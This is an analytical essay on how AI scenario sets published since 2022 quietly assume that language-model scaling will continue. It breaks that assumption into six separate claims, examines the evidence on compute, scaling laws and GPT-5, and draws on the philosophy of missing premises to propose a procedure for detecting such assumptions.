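# Unstated assumptions of continued scaling in AI scenario sets since 2022

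## AI scenario sets since ChatGPT and the trend they start from

An AI scenario set is a group of accounts of how artificial intelligence might develop, which an organisation publishes together so that planners can test their plans against each one. Governments, think tanks, companies and AI safety groups have written many since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of these sets start from the trend that language models, the systems behind chatbots, became more capable as developers gave them more computing power and more text to learn from. Nobody knows how long this trend will continue, but a scenario may depend on it continuing for years, and its author may never mention that assumption.

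*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) traces scenario writing to the 1950s and to military planning, public policy and business strategy. Computer scientists took it up late. In one large digital library of computing research, Barnett and colleagues found an average of two papers a year from 2015 to 2020 that used scenarios to explore new technologies, then 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Of the 59 papers in their sample, 21 were mainly about AI, and 20 of those came out in 2022 or later.

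### What a set is for

An official can test a draft policy, such as a retraining scheme for office workers, by asking how it would fare in each scenario. A policy that works in most of them is robust, and if it fails in one, the official knows what to change or what to watch for. This test does not require probabilities. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) leaves the likelihood of each scenario out of scope and expects the real future to mix elements of several.

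Another reason to use scenarios for AI is that forecasts have done badly. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a 2024 post by Convergence Analysis about existential risk from AI, cites a 2019 tournament in which forecasters on the platform Metaculus only narrowly beat chance on questions about AI progress (another analysis of Metaculus was more favorable). It also cites a tournament in which AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters debated the risk of extinction for months without their views converging. Convergence Analysis still sees a use for forecasting, because most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, and choosing a strategy then requires judging which scenarios are more likely.

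Some authors do set out to predict. They write single-path scenarios, which are detailed storylines, sometimes with alternative endings, that they present as plausible or likely. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, holds such scenarios to a forecaster's standard. The story should obey probability and cause and effect, and its details should fit one another and the present state of the world.

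### How planners build one

GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for civil servants, sets out the usual procedure. Workshop participants first list the drivers, which are the political, economic, social, technological, legal or environmental forces changing the policy area. They then place each driver on a chart with one axis for its importance and one for how certain its outcome is.

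Drivers that are both important and uncertain are the critical uncertainties, and only these go into the scenarios. For each one, the group defines an axis between two opposite outcomes. One of the manual's examples runs from high and steady productivity growth to low and fluctuating productivity. The group picks two independent axes and crosses them to make four boxes. It then works out what life would be like in each box, names the four worlds and writes a narrative for each.

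Planners handle important but near-certain drivers separately, and the manual advises acting on them now. Because planners expect these drivers in any future, they include them in every scenario and therefore call them background drivers or predetermined elements.

An invented example shows the effect. A ferry company that serves an island must decide whether to build a second terminal, with 2040 as its horizon. Its planners list three important factors: tourist numbers, fuel prices and the island's resident population, which has grown every year for three decades. Tourist numbers and fuel prices could go either way, so they become the axes of four scenarios, which combine many or few tourists with cheap or expensive fuel. Everyone agrees that the population will keep growing, so all four scenarios assume it will. The terminal pays for itself in each scenario, and the board approves it.

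The workshop followed the manual correctly, and its four scenarios differ, but all of them assume that the island's population will grow. The text never identifies this as an assumption. Growth appears only in background details, such as a crowded school or a queue for the morning boat. Nobody has tested the terminal against a scenario in which people leave the island.

Holding factors fixed also keeps the number of scenarios manageable. Two axes with two ends each give four combinations, five give 32 and six give 64, so each axis that a workshop treats as settled halves the number to consider. For GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 set, the team had five axes. It removed incoherent combinations until 13 were left, then had experts vote for the final five. Convergence Analysis describes a more extreme case. Kyle Kilian and two co-authors identified 14 parameters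 with 47 possible values between them, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. The researchers used a survey of experts and a computer to reduce these to four. Because planners can't vary every factor, it matters which ones they hold fixed and whether they tell the reader.

The manual does offer a remedy, suggesting that facilitators get people to spell out their assumptions about today's world and then ask what would happen if these stopped being true. But this is optional advice on running a workshop and is not one of the five steps for building scenarios.

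### Training, data and compute

A language model is, in effect, a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that might come next. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters. Before training they are random, so the model's predictions are worthless. Developers then feed it text, measure how far each prediction was from the word that actually followed, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over an enormous body of text, called the training data.

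Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A model with more parameters does more arithmetic for each word of training text, so training with ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes about a hundred times the compute.

Developers came to expect larger models to be better mainly because larger models had been better for about a decade. GO-Science wrote in 2025 that bigger models were generally more capable, but that the improvement was not always smooth and was sometimes surprising. Some skills, such as addition and multiplication, seemed to appear only above a certain size, though researchers dispute how sudden this was. By 2020 researchers had also fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a model's prediction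 error to its size, data and compute. Developers could then estimate a larger model's error before paying to train it, which made an expensive training run seem less risky.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US research organisation RAND, puts the growth in training compute for the most advanced models at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. At that pace, compute multiplies by between 1,000 and almost 8,000 in five years. Scores on an exam covering 57 subjects also rose, from about 44% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to more than 86% for several models by 2024. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model fails half the time. This length grew faster still, from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in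 February 2026, according to the METR figures in GO-Science's 2026 set. Better training methods contributed to these gains along with compute and data, so the figures do not show how much scale alone achieved.

### The scenario writing since late 2022

GO-Science has produced two scenario sets for use inside government. In the International Monetary Fund's magazine, the economist Anton Korinek offered three scenarios with different arrival dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, ranges from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. CFG selected its scenarios for their use to policymakers, and drew on real events, expert opinion and structured methods. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published *AI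 National Security Scenarios* as a special report.

Companies also plan this way. *Core Views on AI Safety*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out three scenarios that differ in how hard it is to make AI safe. Kilian and his co-authors published their four scenarios in the journal *Futures*. Two of the best-known texts from people worried about AI risk are single-path scenarios: *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors.

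| Publisher or author | Date | Horizon | Scenarios | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, first set (government) | April 2025, from work done in 2023 | 2030 | 5 | Stress-testing UK policy |
| GO-Science, second set (government) | June 2026 | 2030 | 5 | Stress-testing, and a shared baseline for departments |
| Korinek, in the IMF's magazine (international body) | 2023 | About 20 years | 3 | Planning for different AGI dates |
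| CFG (think tank) | – | – | 5 | Stress-testing policy |
| *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI (think tank) | – | – | Several | Preparing governments for security risks |
| Anthropic (business) | 2023 | – | 3 | Guiding safety research |
| Kilian and co-authors (AI risk research) | August 2023 | – | 4 | Comparing risks from advanced AI |
| Aschenbrenner (single path) | June 2024 | About 2027 to 2030 | 1 | Arguing that AGI is near |
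| Kokotajlo and co-authors (single path) | April 2025 | Late 2020s | 1 | Tracing one path to AGI and beyond |

### RAND's review of the field

The RAND review, published in April 2026, is a broad survey of how people forecast AGI. Language models did most of the drafting, while the human authors directed the work, revised the text and checked every citation. Sarma and colleagues say it is not a systematic review, since much of the literature is on blogs and forecasting platforms rather than in academic journals.

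Expected dates for human-level AI have moved sharply closer. In a 2022 survey the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and in the 2023 survey the median was 2047. On Metaculus the median for AGI fell from about 2070, as forecast in 2020, to about 2033 in early 2026, although the platform's definition is easier to meet than most. The direction of the shift is better evidence than any single year, because the answers depend heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median was 2116.

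Forecasting methods have serious gaps. Sarma and colleagues judge that AGI has not arrived, so nobody can score a forecaster's record on it. Tests of AI ability stop being useful, often within two years, as AI models approach the maximum score. Small teams or single authors build the most influential forecasting models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, adversarial reviews of the leading forecasting models, and a common record of the assumptions behind each model.

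The review covers scenario analysis in only three paragraphs of an appendix, much less than its title suggests. Its recent examples are *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, both single-path texts. It notes a standing dispute about such writing. Defenders value the detail because critics have to say which step they doubt, while sceptics answer that a chain of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. The review proposes a record of assumptions for forecasting models, such as those that project AGI dates from compute, but not for scenario sets, whose writers must also decide what to hold fixed.

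In their review, Sarma and colleagues treat scaling as arguably the central disagreement in the field. They ask separately whether more compute and data will keep bringing gains and whether those gains would ever amount to general intelligence. They also grade the robustness of the signals that forecasters rely on, rating trends in compute and investment high, the continuation of scaling laws medium, and any specific date low.

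Their own analysis rests on the signal they grade medium. The introduction states that it "largely assumes that the current trajectory of investment, scaling, and improvement will persist". They add that this is not certain, and that a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could end it. They think lasting stagnation would substantially change the strategic picture, but they do not develop that case in detail. They state the assumption openly on the second page of the introduction, but the summary at the front, which is all that many busy officials will read, gives the findings and recommendations without it.

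The RAND paper states the assumption explicitly. It is still unclear which of the scenario texts in the table depend on continued scaling, and whether a reader would know that they do.

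## The separate claims inside "scaling continues"

Sarma and colleagues name investment, scaling and improvement in their assumption, but the phrase "scaling continues" does not distinguish between them. Investors could keep paying for larger models that are no better than the old ones. A banking crisis could also cut off funding even though larger models would have been better.

The scaling-continuation premise is that, for as long as a scenario lasts, developers can keep adding compute and data to language models and that doing so will keep producing more capable systems. It contains at least six claims, any one of which could fail while the others hold.

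| | Claim | How it could fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute, power, chips and data can keep growing | Grid operators cannot connect new data centres fast enough, although investors would pay for them |
| 2 | Someone keeps paying | Lenders stop financing data centres, although chips and electricity are available |
| 3 | Prediction error keeps falling as the scaling law predicts | A much larger model makes more errors than the formula predicted |
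| 4 | Lower error yields new abilities | A new model predicts text better but can do nothing that the old one could not |
| 5 | Those abilities carry over to real work | A model passes accountancy exams, but firms still cannot trust it with a client's books |
| 6 | Language models remain the leading approach | A different kind of system overtakes language models while they are still improving |

A scenario in which language models do most office work by 2032 requires all six claims to be true. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 53%. But the claims are linked, because investors pay for data centres in the expectation of abilities that businesses will buy. This link raises the joint probability above 53%, but it also means that one disappointing product could end the spending.

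### Compute and the money to buy it

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four possible constraints would allow. The table gives the results as multiples of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch put that compute at roughly 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

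| Constraint | Estimated supply or limit by 2030 | Largest run, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Power, several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 3,000 to 10 million times |
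| Latency | Steps that must happen one after another, however many chips share the work | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. Its power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt, simpler arithmetic to double that saving, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Meta's 27 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States were drawing about 20 gigawatts when the estimate was made.

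Epoch AI studied whether continued scaling was feasible and left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. A scenario writer who cites the study to show that scaling will continue therefore has support for the claim about inputs but very little for the claim about spending.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, does address funding. It estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year. If that trend continues, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, and the chips and buildings for one such model would cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI thought this investment could pay off because AI companies' revenue was tripling every year and AI that automated a good part of the economy would be worth trillions. Epoch AI acknowledges that the argument is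 circular, because investment buys compute, compute brings abilities, and the prospect of those abilities attracts more investment. The cycle could also reverse, and Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

So far neither the inputs nor the money has run out. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. Spending has risen just as steeply in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. The fivefold figure is somewhat uncertain, however, because AI companies have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use, and Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

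This pace may not last, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used in training runs. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You explains that leading developers have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI had perhaps 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. He thinks the growth in compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".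 He does not expect progress to stop when that growth slows, since chips would still improve and companies could still train new models on the compute they had.

The length of training runs has also grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in scale. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027.

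Training data could limit scaling even if there are enough chips. In the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov expects developers to run short of fresh training text from 2027. He estimates that compute for the largest training run will grow about 15-fold between 2026 and 2028, but only 11-fold in the three years after that. These are one person's estimates, based on guesses about unpublished models. Still, the difference from Epoch AI's estimates matters for scenarios set after 2030, because a planner who extends the fivefold trend to 2031 would assume far more compute than Nesov expects.

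### What the scaling law predicts

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted this formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Developers choose both. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments.

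E is the error that even a perfect model would make. For example, a reader who has seen "She opened the" cannot know whether "door" or "letter" comes next. The second term is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters. The constant A sets its size, and α (alpha) sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. The third term is the extra error from limited training text, with B and β (beta) playing the same roles. Scaling can remove only the second and third terms, which together are called the reducible error.

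| Constant | 2022 estimate | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants from 240 data points, which they recovered from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each dot. The 2022 constants fitted those points badly, partly because they had been rounded (the main text of the 2022 paper gives β as 0.28) and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original lead authors confirmed. The 2022 constants also implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had trained their own best model, Chinchilla, on 20 per parameter. The new constants imply about 20. The re-estimate therefore replaces the 2022 constants but keeps the form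 of the equation.

Epoch AI thought a 10,000-fold increase in training compute was feasible between GPT-4 and 2030. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with that much more compute could use 100 times the parameters and 100 times the text. Splitting the increase evenly is close to the best choice. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of text to parameters hardly changes with compute when α and β are nearly equal.

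With the 2022 constants, increasing parameters and data 100-fold each shrinks the parameter term to 100^−0.339, or 21%, of its old value and the data term to 100^−0.285, or 27%, leaving roughly a quarter of the reducible error. With the 2024 constants, the terms shrink to 20% and 19%, leaving about a fifth.

That gain has little effect on the total error because the reducible part was small to begin with. For a model of Chinchilla's size (70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens), the 2024 constants give a total error of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten thousand times more compute lowers the total by 6%, to 1.85. L is an average of logarithms, so it can be converted into the typical probability the model gave to the actual next token. That probability rises from 13.9% to 15.8%, and a perfect model would reach only 16.2%.

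The decimals are not reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula describes the 2022 experiments well as a whole, but when it was fitted to small runs and used to predict larger ones, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. A training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would use about 340,000 times the compute of Chinchilla, which was larger than any of the models behind the formula.

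### From lower error to useful work

L is the average error over every token in a large body of text, and the formula has no term for specific skills such as writing a contract or finding a software bug. Most of the tokens have little to do with any particular skill. A 6% fall in L could come from slightly better guesses about punctuation and common phrases, or from a model learning to do algebra, which would lower the error sharply on a few tokens and leave the rest unchanged. Someone who knows only L cannot tell these cases apart, so a scenario writer needs separate evidence to infer abilities from error, and further evidence to infer effects on jobs from abilities.

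The usual evidence for claims about abilities is test scores. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI argues that once models begin to make substantive progress on a task as they scale up, they tend to keep improving predictably. This argument applies only to tasks where progress has already begun. The 2025 report gave proving a substantial new theorem unaided as an example of a task that scaling had improved little so far. About a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described how that model had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, where the best previous bound was 240. The model had also improved a result on large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. A planner who listed only the abilities with a rising trend line in 2025 would have left out original mathematics.

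Scaling can bring abilities that nobody extrapolated, so a scenario can be too cautious. Epoch AI stated explicitly that scaling trends could not show when AI would match skilled people at every cognitive task.

The step from test scores to real work has been less dependable. When Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025 with what happened, forecasters had been mostly right about test scores but had mixed results on real-world effects. OpenAI's published scores for Astra are similarly uneven. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 40.9% on OpenAI's own collection of data science tasks.

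Even a very capable system can also face delays unrelated to its ability. For example, the drugs that regulators will approve by 2030 were already in development in 2025. *AI in 2030* therefore treats it as unlikely that AI's contributions will lead to approved medicines by then under current rules. A scenario with AI-designed medicines in pharmacies in 2030 would need faster clinical trials as well as better models.

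### Physical compute and efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how good a model the developer gets from a given amount of physical compute. Efficiency and compute have grown together for years, so it is easy to credit one with gains that came from the other.

Chinchilla shows that these claims are separate. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including the 57-subject exam, where it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher. The researchers had found a better way to divide the compute budget between parameters and text. Until then, many developers had followed a 2020 scaling law, which recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the text.

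Forecasters sometimes multiply the two quantities and call the product effective compute. Nesov's 2028 model uses 15 times the physical compute of his 2026 model, but he counts this as a 30-fold increase because he expects a more efficient design, in which only a small part of the model is active for each token. If a scenario mentions 30 times more compute, the reader needs to know whether that means physical or effective compute, because chip supplies and power limits constrain only physical compute.

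It is also unclear what to count as a model's training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that the training runs that produced released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generating synthetic training data and models that were never released. Companies discover more efficient methods through some of those experiments, so if compute became scarce, efficiency might also improve more slowly. A scenario writer therefore can't safely assume that efficiency gains will make up for a shortage of compute.

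### How "scaling" changed its meaning

In 2023, scaling an AI system meant pre-training a larger one. Pre-training is the stage the formula describes, in which the model learns to predict text. The word "scaling" now also covers three other uses of compute.

One is reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers had long done some training of this kind after pre-training, but it used very little compute until 2024. Another is compute used while answering, when a model writes pages of reasoning before it replies. The most recent is AI help with research, in which models write code and run experiments for the people building their successors. METR attributed most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to this help. Each has its own limits. Millions of automated researchers,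 for instance, would still have to divide up their work and combine the results, and Epoch AI published a report in July 2026 on how that could hold back progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of AI ability and finds that progress on three of them sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Reasoning models, which combine reinforcement learning with long written reasoning, made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual programming problems with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration, although it had little data from before 2024.

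An author in 2023 might have predicted that AI would do a day's software work by 2026 because developers would pre-train much larger models. METR's estimate of 12 hours by February 2026 would appear to confirm the prediction, but the reason given would be incomplete at best, because much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from compute used while the model answers.

The cause matters to anyone who uses the scenario to plan. Pre-training covers every subject that people write about, so the author would have expected gains in every field, in social work as much as in software, but reinforcement learning helps most where a computer can check the answer. The author would also have told officials to watch the size of training runs for early warning. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 appeared, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, so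 an official who followed that advice would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. The fivefold annual growth in Epoch AI's trend describes the models that used the most compute, which were often not the best ones.

The claim that language models remain the leading approach has also become harder to check, because the systems of 2026 still predict tokens but their developers keep changing the design. Latent Space, an industry newsletter, calls GPT-6 Astra "lightly looped", which suggests that it passes text through some of the same layers more than once, though the newsletter gives no source. A system that learns from experience as it works would be a clearer break. When Epoch AI had leading models play the same board game 30 times, the models did not improve and stayed far below expert players. If another kind of system could learn this way, it might overtake language models even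 while they kept improving with scale.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In 2025 two OpenAI releases started an argument about whether scaling had ended. The argument was hard to settle because the two sides were often discussing different claims.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, headlines in late 2024 said scaling was dead, based on reports that companies were getting poor returns from larger pre-training runs. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people and seemed to confirm those reports. You told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

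*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, checks whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the trend. It uses eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much test scores should rise with compute. The models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but Meta released them within eight months, so their methods differ little. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute and did as well as the estimate predicted or better. The test is rough because it applies a pattern from one company's models to another's. But it suggests that GPT-4.5 disappointed people because a cheaper route to better results had appeared, while pre-training was still working about as well as before.

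Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT used about 100 times the training compute of its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less than even GPT-4.5. It explains that new reinforcement learning methods let a developer reach the same performance with less pre-training. For example, a developer might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the training that follows. With the new methods, it could get equal performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million afterward. Epoch AI warns that the size of this saving is a rough estimate that varies from test to test.

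A run that followed the old pattern was also barely possible. By You's estimate, it would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

Some policymakers took GPT-5 as proof that progress was ending. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, a blog post from the time, describes officials in Washington quickly deciding that the model was a failure and that AGI was no longer a worry. The post argues that this was a serious misreading, since GPT-5's main versions were the best available in their classes.

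The episode looks less dramatic than either side made it when the six claims are considered separately. Growth in final training runs paused at one company, OpenAI, partly because it was short of chips. Its spending still rose, with Epoch AI estimating its research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Pre-training still appeared to bring the expected gains, and abilities improved. Scaling had stalled in the size of GPT-5's training run but was continuing in nearly every other respect.

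OpenAI has not published the compute behind either model, so most of the argument rests on Epoch AI's estimates. Transformer's article also relies on those estimates, and its author helped edit Epoch AI's piece, so the two should not count as independent sources.

Epoch AI also predicted that reinforcement learning would use up its easy gains within about a year, after which OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 on more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but it did not give the compute figure needed to check this prediction. Large pre-training runs may have returned elsewhere. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic used about 10^27 operations to train Claude Mythos, roughly 50 times GPT-4's total and close to Epoch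 AI's long-run trend. He based this on Anthropic's overall chip supply, and nobody outside the company can confirm it.

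## What makes a premise unstated, and how to find it

A scenario can depend on any of these six claims without mentioning it. To show that it does, a reader must show that the scenario needs the claim and that the text leaves it out. Philosophers have long worked on the same problem in ordinary arguments, which also leave premises unstated.

### Arguments with a missing premise

Philosophers call an argument with a missing premise an enthymeme. Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, takes an example from Aristotle: Doreius has won a contest with a crown for a prize, because he has won at the Olympics. The conclusion follows only if Olympic winners receive crowns, a premise Aristotle thought a speaker could leave out because everybody knew it.

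Most real arguments leave a premise unstated. Hitchcock sampled arguments from scholarly books and from calls to radio programmes, and found that the conclusion followed strictly from the stated premises in only 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the spoken ones. An unstated premise in a scenario therefore doesn't by itself show that the author was careless or hiding something.

The philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished used assumptions from needed assumptions. *Unstated Premises* (Burke, 1985) explains that a used assumption is a reason the author relied on, consciously or not. Readers have to infer it by asking what would best explain the author's words. A needed assumption is one the argument requires for its stated reasons to support its conclusion, whatever the author had in mind.

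A scenario's premises about scaling can differ from its author's beliefs. An economist may privately expect scaling to stop in 2027 and still write a scenario that requires it to continue until 2032. Someone who firmly believes in scaling may write a scenario about copyright law that would work just as well with today's models. An official who is testing a policy should care about what the scenario depends on, because the author's beliefs don't affect whether the policy succeeds.

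Other claims would only strengthen an argument. Suppose the ferry company's new terminal breaks even as long as the island's population does not fall. Continued population growth at the old rate would strengthen the case for building the terminal, but the case doesn't require it.

In *Necessary Assumptions*, Plumer counts an assumption as necessary if the argument as stated, without it, could not be fully cogent while the assumption was false. To apply this test, a reader supposes that the assumption is false, keeps everything the author stated, and checks whether the conclusion still follows.

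Plumer's main example comes from the entrance test for American law schools. The argument is that a railway carrying both commuters and freight serves neither group well, so a successful railway must concentrate on one. This assumes that a railway cannot succeed unless it serves its customers well. If a railway could succeed while serving them badly, the stated reason would not support the conclusion. The broader claim that no business can succeed without serving its customers well would also fill the gap, but an argument about railways does not need it.

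The negation test applies the same idea to scenarios. The reader supposes that a premise is false and checks whether the story still makes sense. Because a scenario is a story rather than an argument, the reader must first decide what counts as its conclusion. There are usually several candidates, including the state of the world at the end date, the claim that the set covers the futures worth planning for, and any advice that the authors draw from the set. The advice may depend on a premise even if every story makes sense without it.

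A premise is unstated when a scenario's conclusions depend on it but it is not asserted in the text readers are expected to use. For most officials, that text is the main report, and often only its summary, so a premise that appears only in a technical supplement on another web page is still unstated.

### Statements that disclose a premise

Scenario writers can rely on a premise quite openly. The ferry company's planners could have handled population growth in any of these ways:

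| What the planners write | What it is |
|---|---|
| "If the island keeps growing, a second terminal will pay for itself." | An openly conditional scenario |
| "We expect the population to grow and assume this in all four scenarios." | A declared background driver |
| "We did not consider futures in which people leave the island." | A limit of scope |
| "Births and building permits point to growth of 1% a year until 2040." | A finding |
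| "The school is crowded and the queue for the morning boat is long." | An unstated premise |

Anyone who reads one of the top four sentences knows what to question. The finding may be wrong, but readers can check its evidence. A limit of scope works only if it names the possibility it excludes. Readers learn nothing about population or scaling from the common statement that scenarios are not predictions.

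A premise that is stated in a scenario can also go unstated in the recommendation based on it. The planners might write "if the island keeps growing" in their introduction and then recommend the terminal on the last page without repeating the condition.

### Levels of disclosure

There are four levels of disclosure: a premise can be absent from the report, appear only in an annex or supplement, appear in the main text as an assumption, or vary across the scenarios. These levels are easy to apply when a report has one clear sentence about scaling, but many reports lack one.

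When a premise appears only in an annex, critics cannot fairly call it hidden, but a minister who reads only the main report will not know about it, so for that reader it is still unstated. The annex level records both facts. RAND's review is a milder case because it states its assumption in the introduction but not in the summary, so it counts as main text, with a note about the summary.

A premise may also appear as an event in the story, such as "by 2029 the largest models used a thousand times more compute". If only some scenarios include the event, the set varies the premise. If every scenario includes it and the authors never comment on it, the case is like the crowded school, and the right level is "nowhere".

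A premise is harder to classify when a scenario set varies only part of it. Suppose AI improves quickly in one scenario and slowly in another, but doesn't stop improving in any. The set varies the speed of progress but assumes that progress continues. A single level for the whole set would hide this, so a coder (the person who classifies the text) should assign a level to each claim separately.

### The procedure

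Analysts and planners already have methods for examining their own assumptions. In a key assumptions check, intelligence analysts list what they have taken for granted in reaching a judgement and ask what would make each item untrue. In assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army, planners identify the assumptions a plan most depends on, choose signs that would show an assumption is failing, and prepare for that failure. The procedure below is for an outsider who has only the published text.

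1. Write down what AI can do at the end date in every scenario. Scenarios with very different titles and moods often turn out to contain similar AI. This step fails when the authors describe only effects, since high unemployment could come from highly capable AI or from an ordinary recession.

2. Find the capability floor, which is the least capable AI that any scenario in the set allows at its end date, and compare it with AI at the time of writing. If the floor is much higher, every scenario needs further progress. The date of drafting matters here, because GO-Science's first set came out in 2025 but drew on work from 2023. A low floor clears only the scenario that contains it, and the others may still depend on scaling.

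3. Date any slowdown. A scenario in which progress stalls in 2029 still needs it to continue until 2029. Many stories have no dates, however, and a slowdown in how fast firms adopt AI is easy to mistake for a slowdown in what AI can do.

4. List the causes the authors give for progress, such as more compute, better methods or more investment. If they give none, the reader cannot tell which of the six claims they had in mind. A cause on the list may still be unnecessary, since a story can mention larger data centres without depending on them.

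5. Apply the negation test to each of the six claims. Suppose that the claim becomes false on the day of publication, change nothing else, and ask whether the end state and the advice still make sense. Only this step shows that a scenario needs a claim. Its weakness is that an inventive coder can save any story by adding a lucky breakthrough. A reasonable rule is to allow a rescue only if the text mentions it or if it was already under way when the authors wrote.

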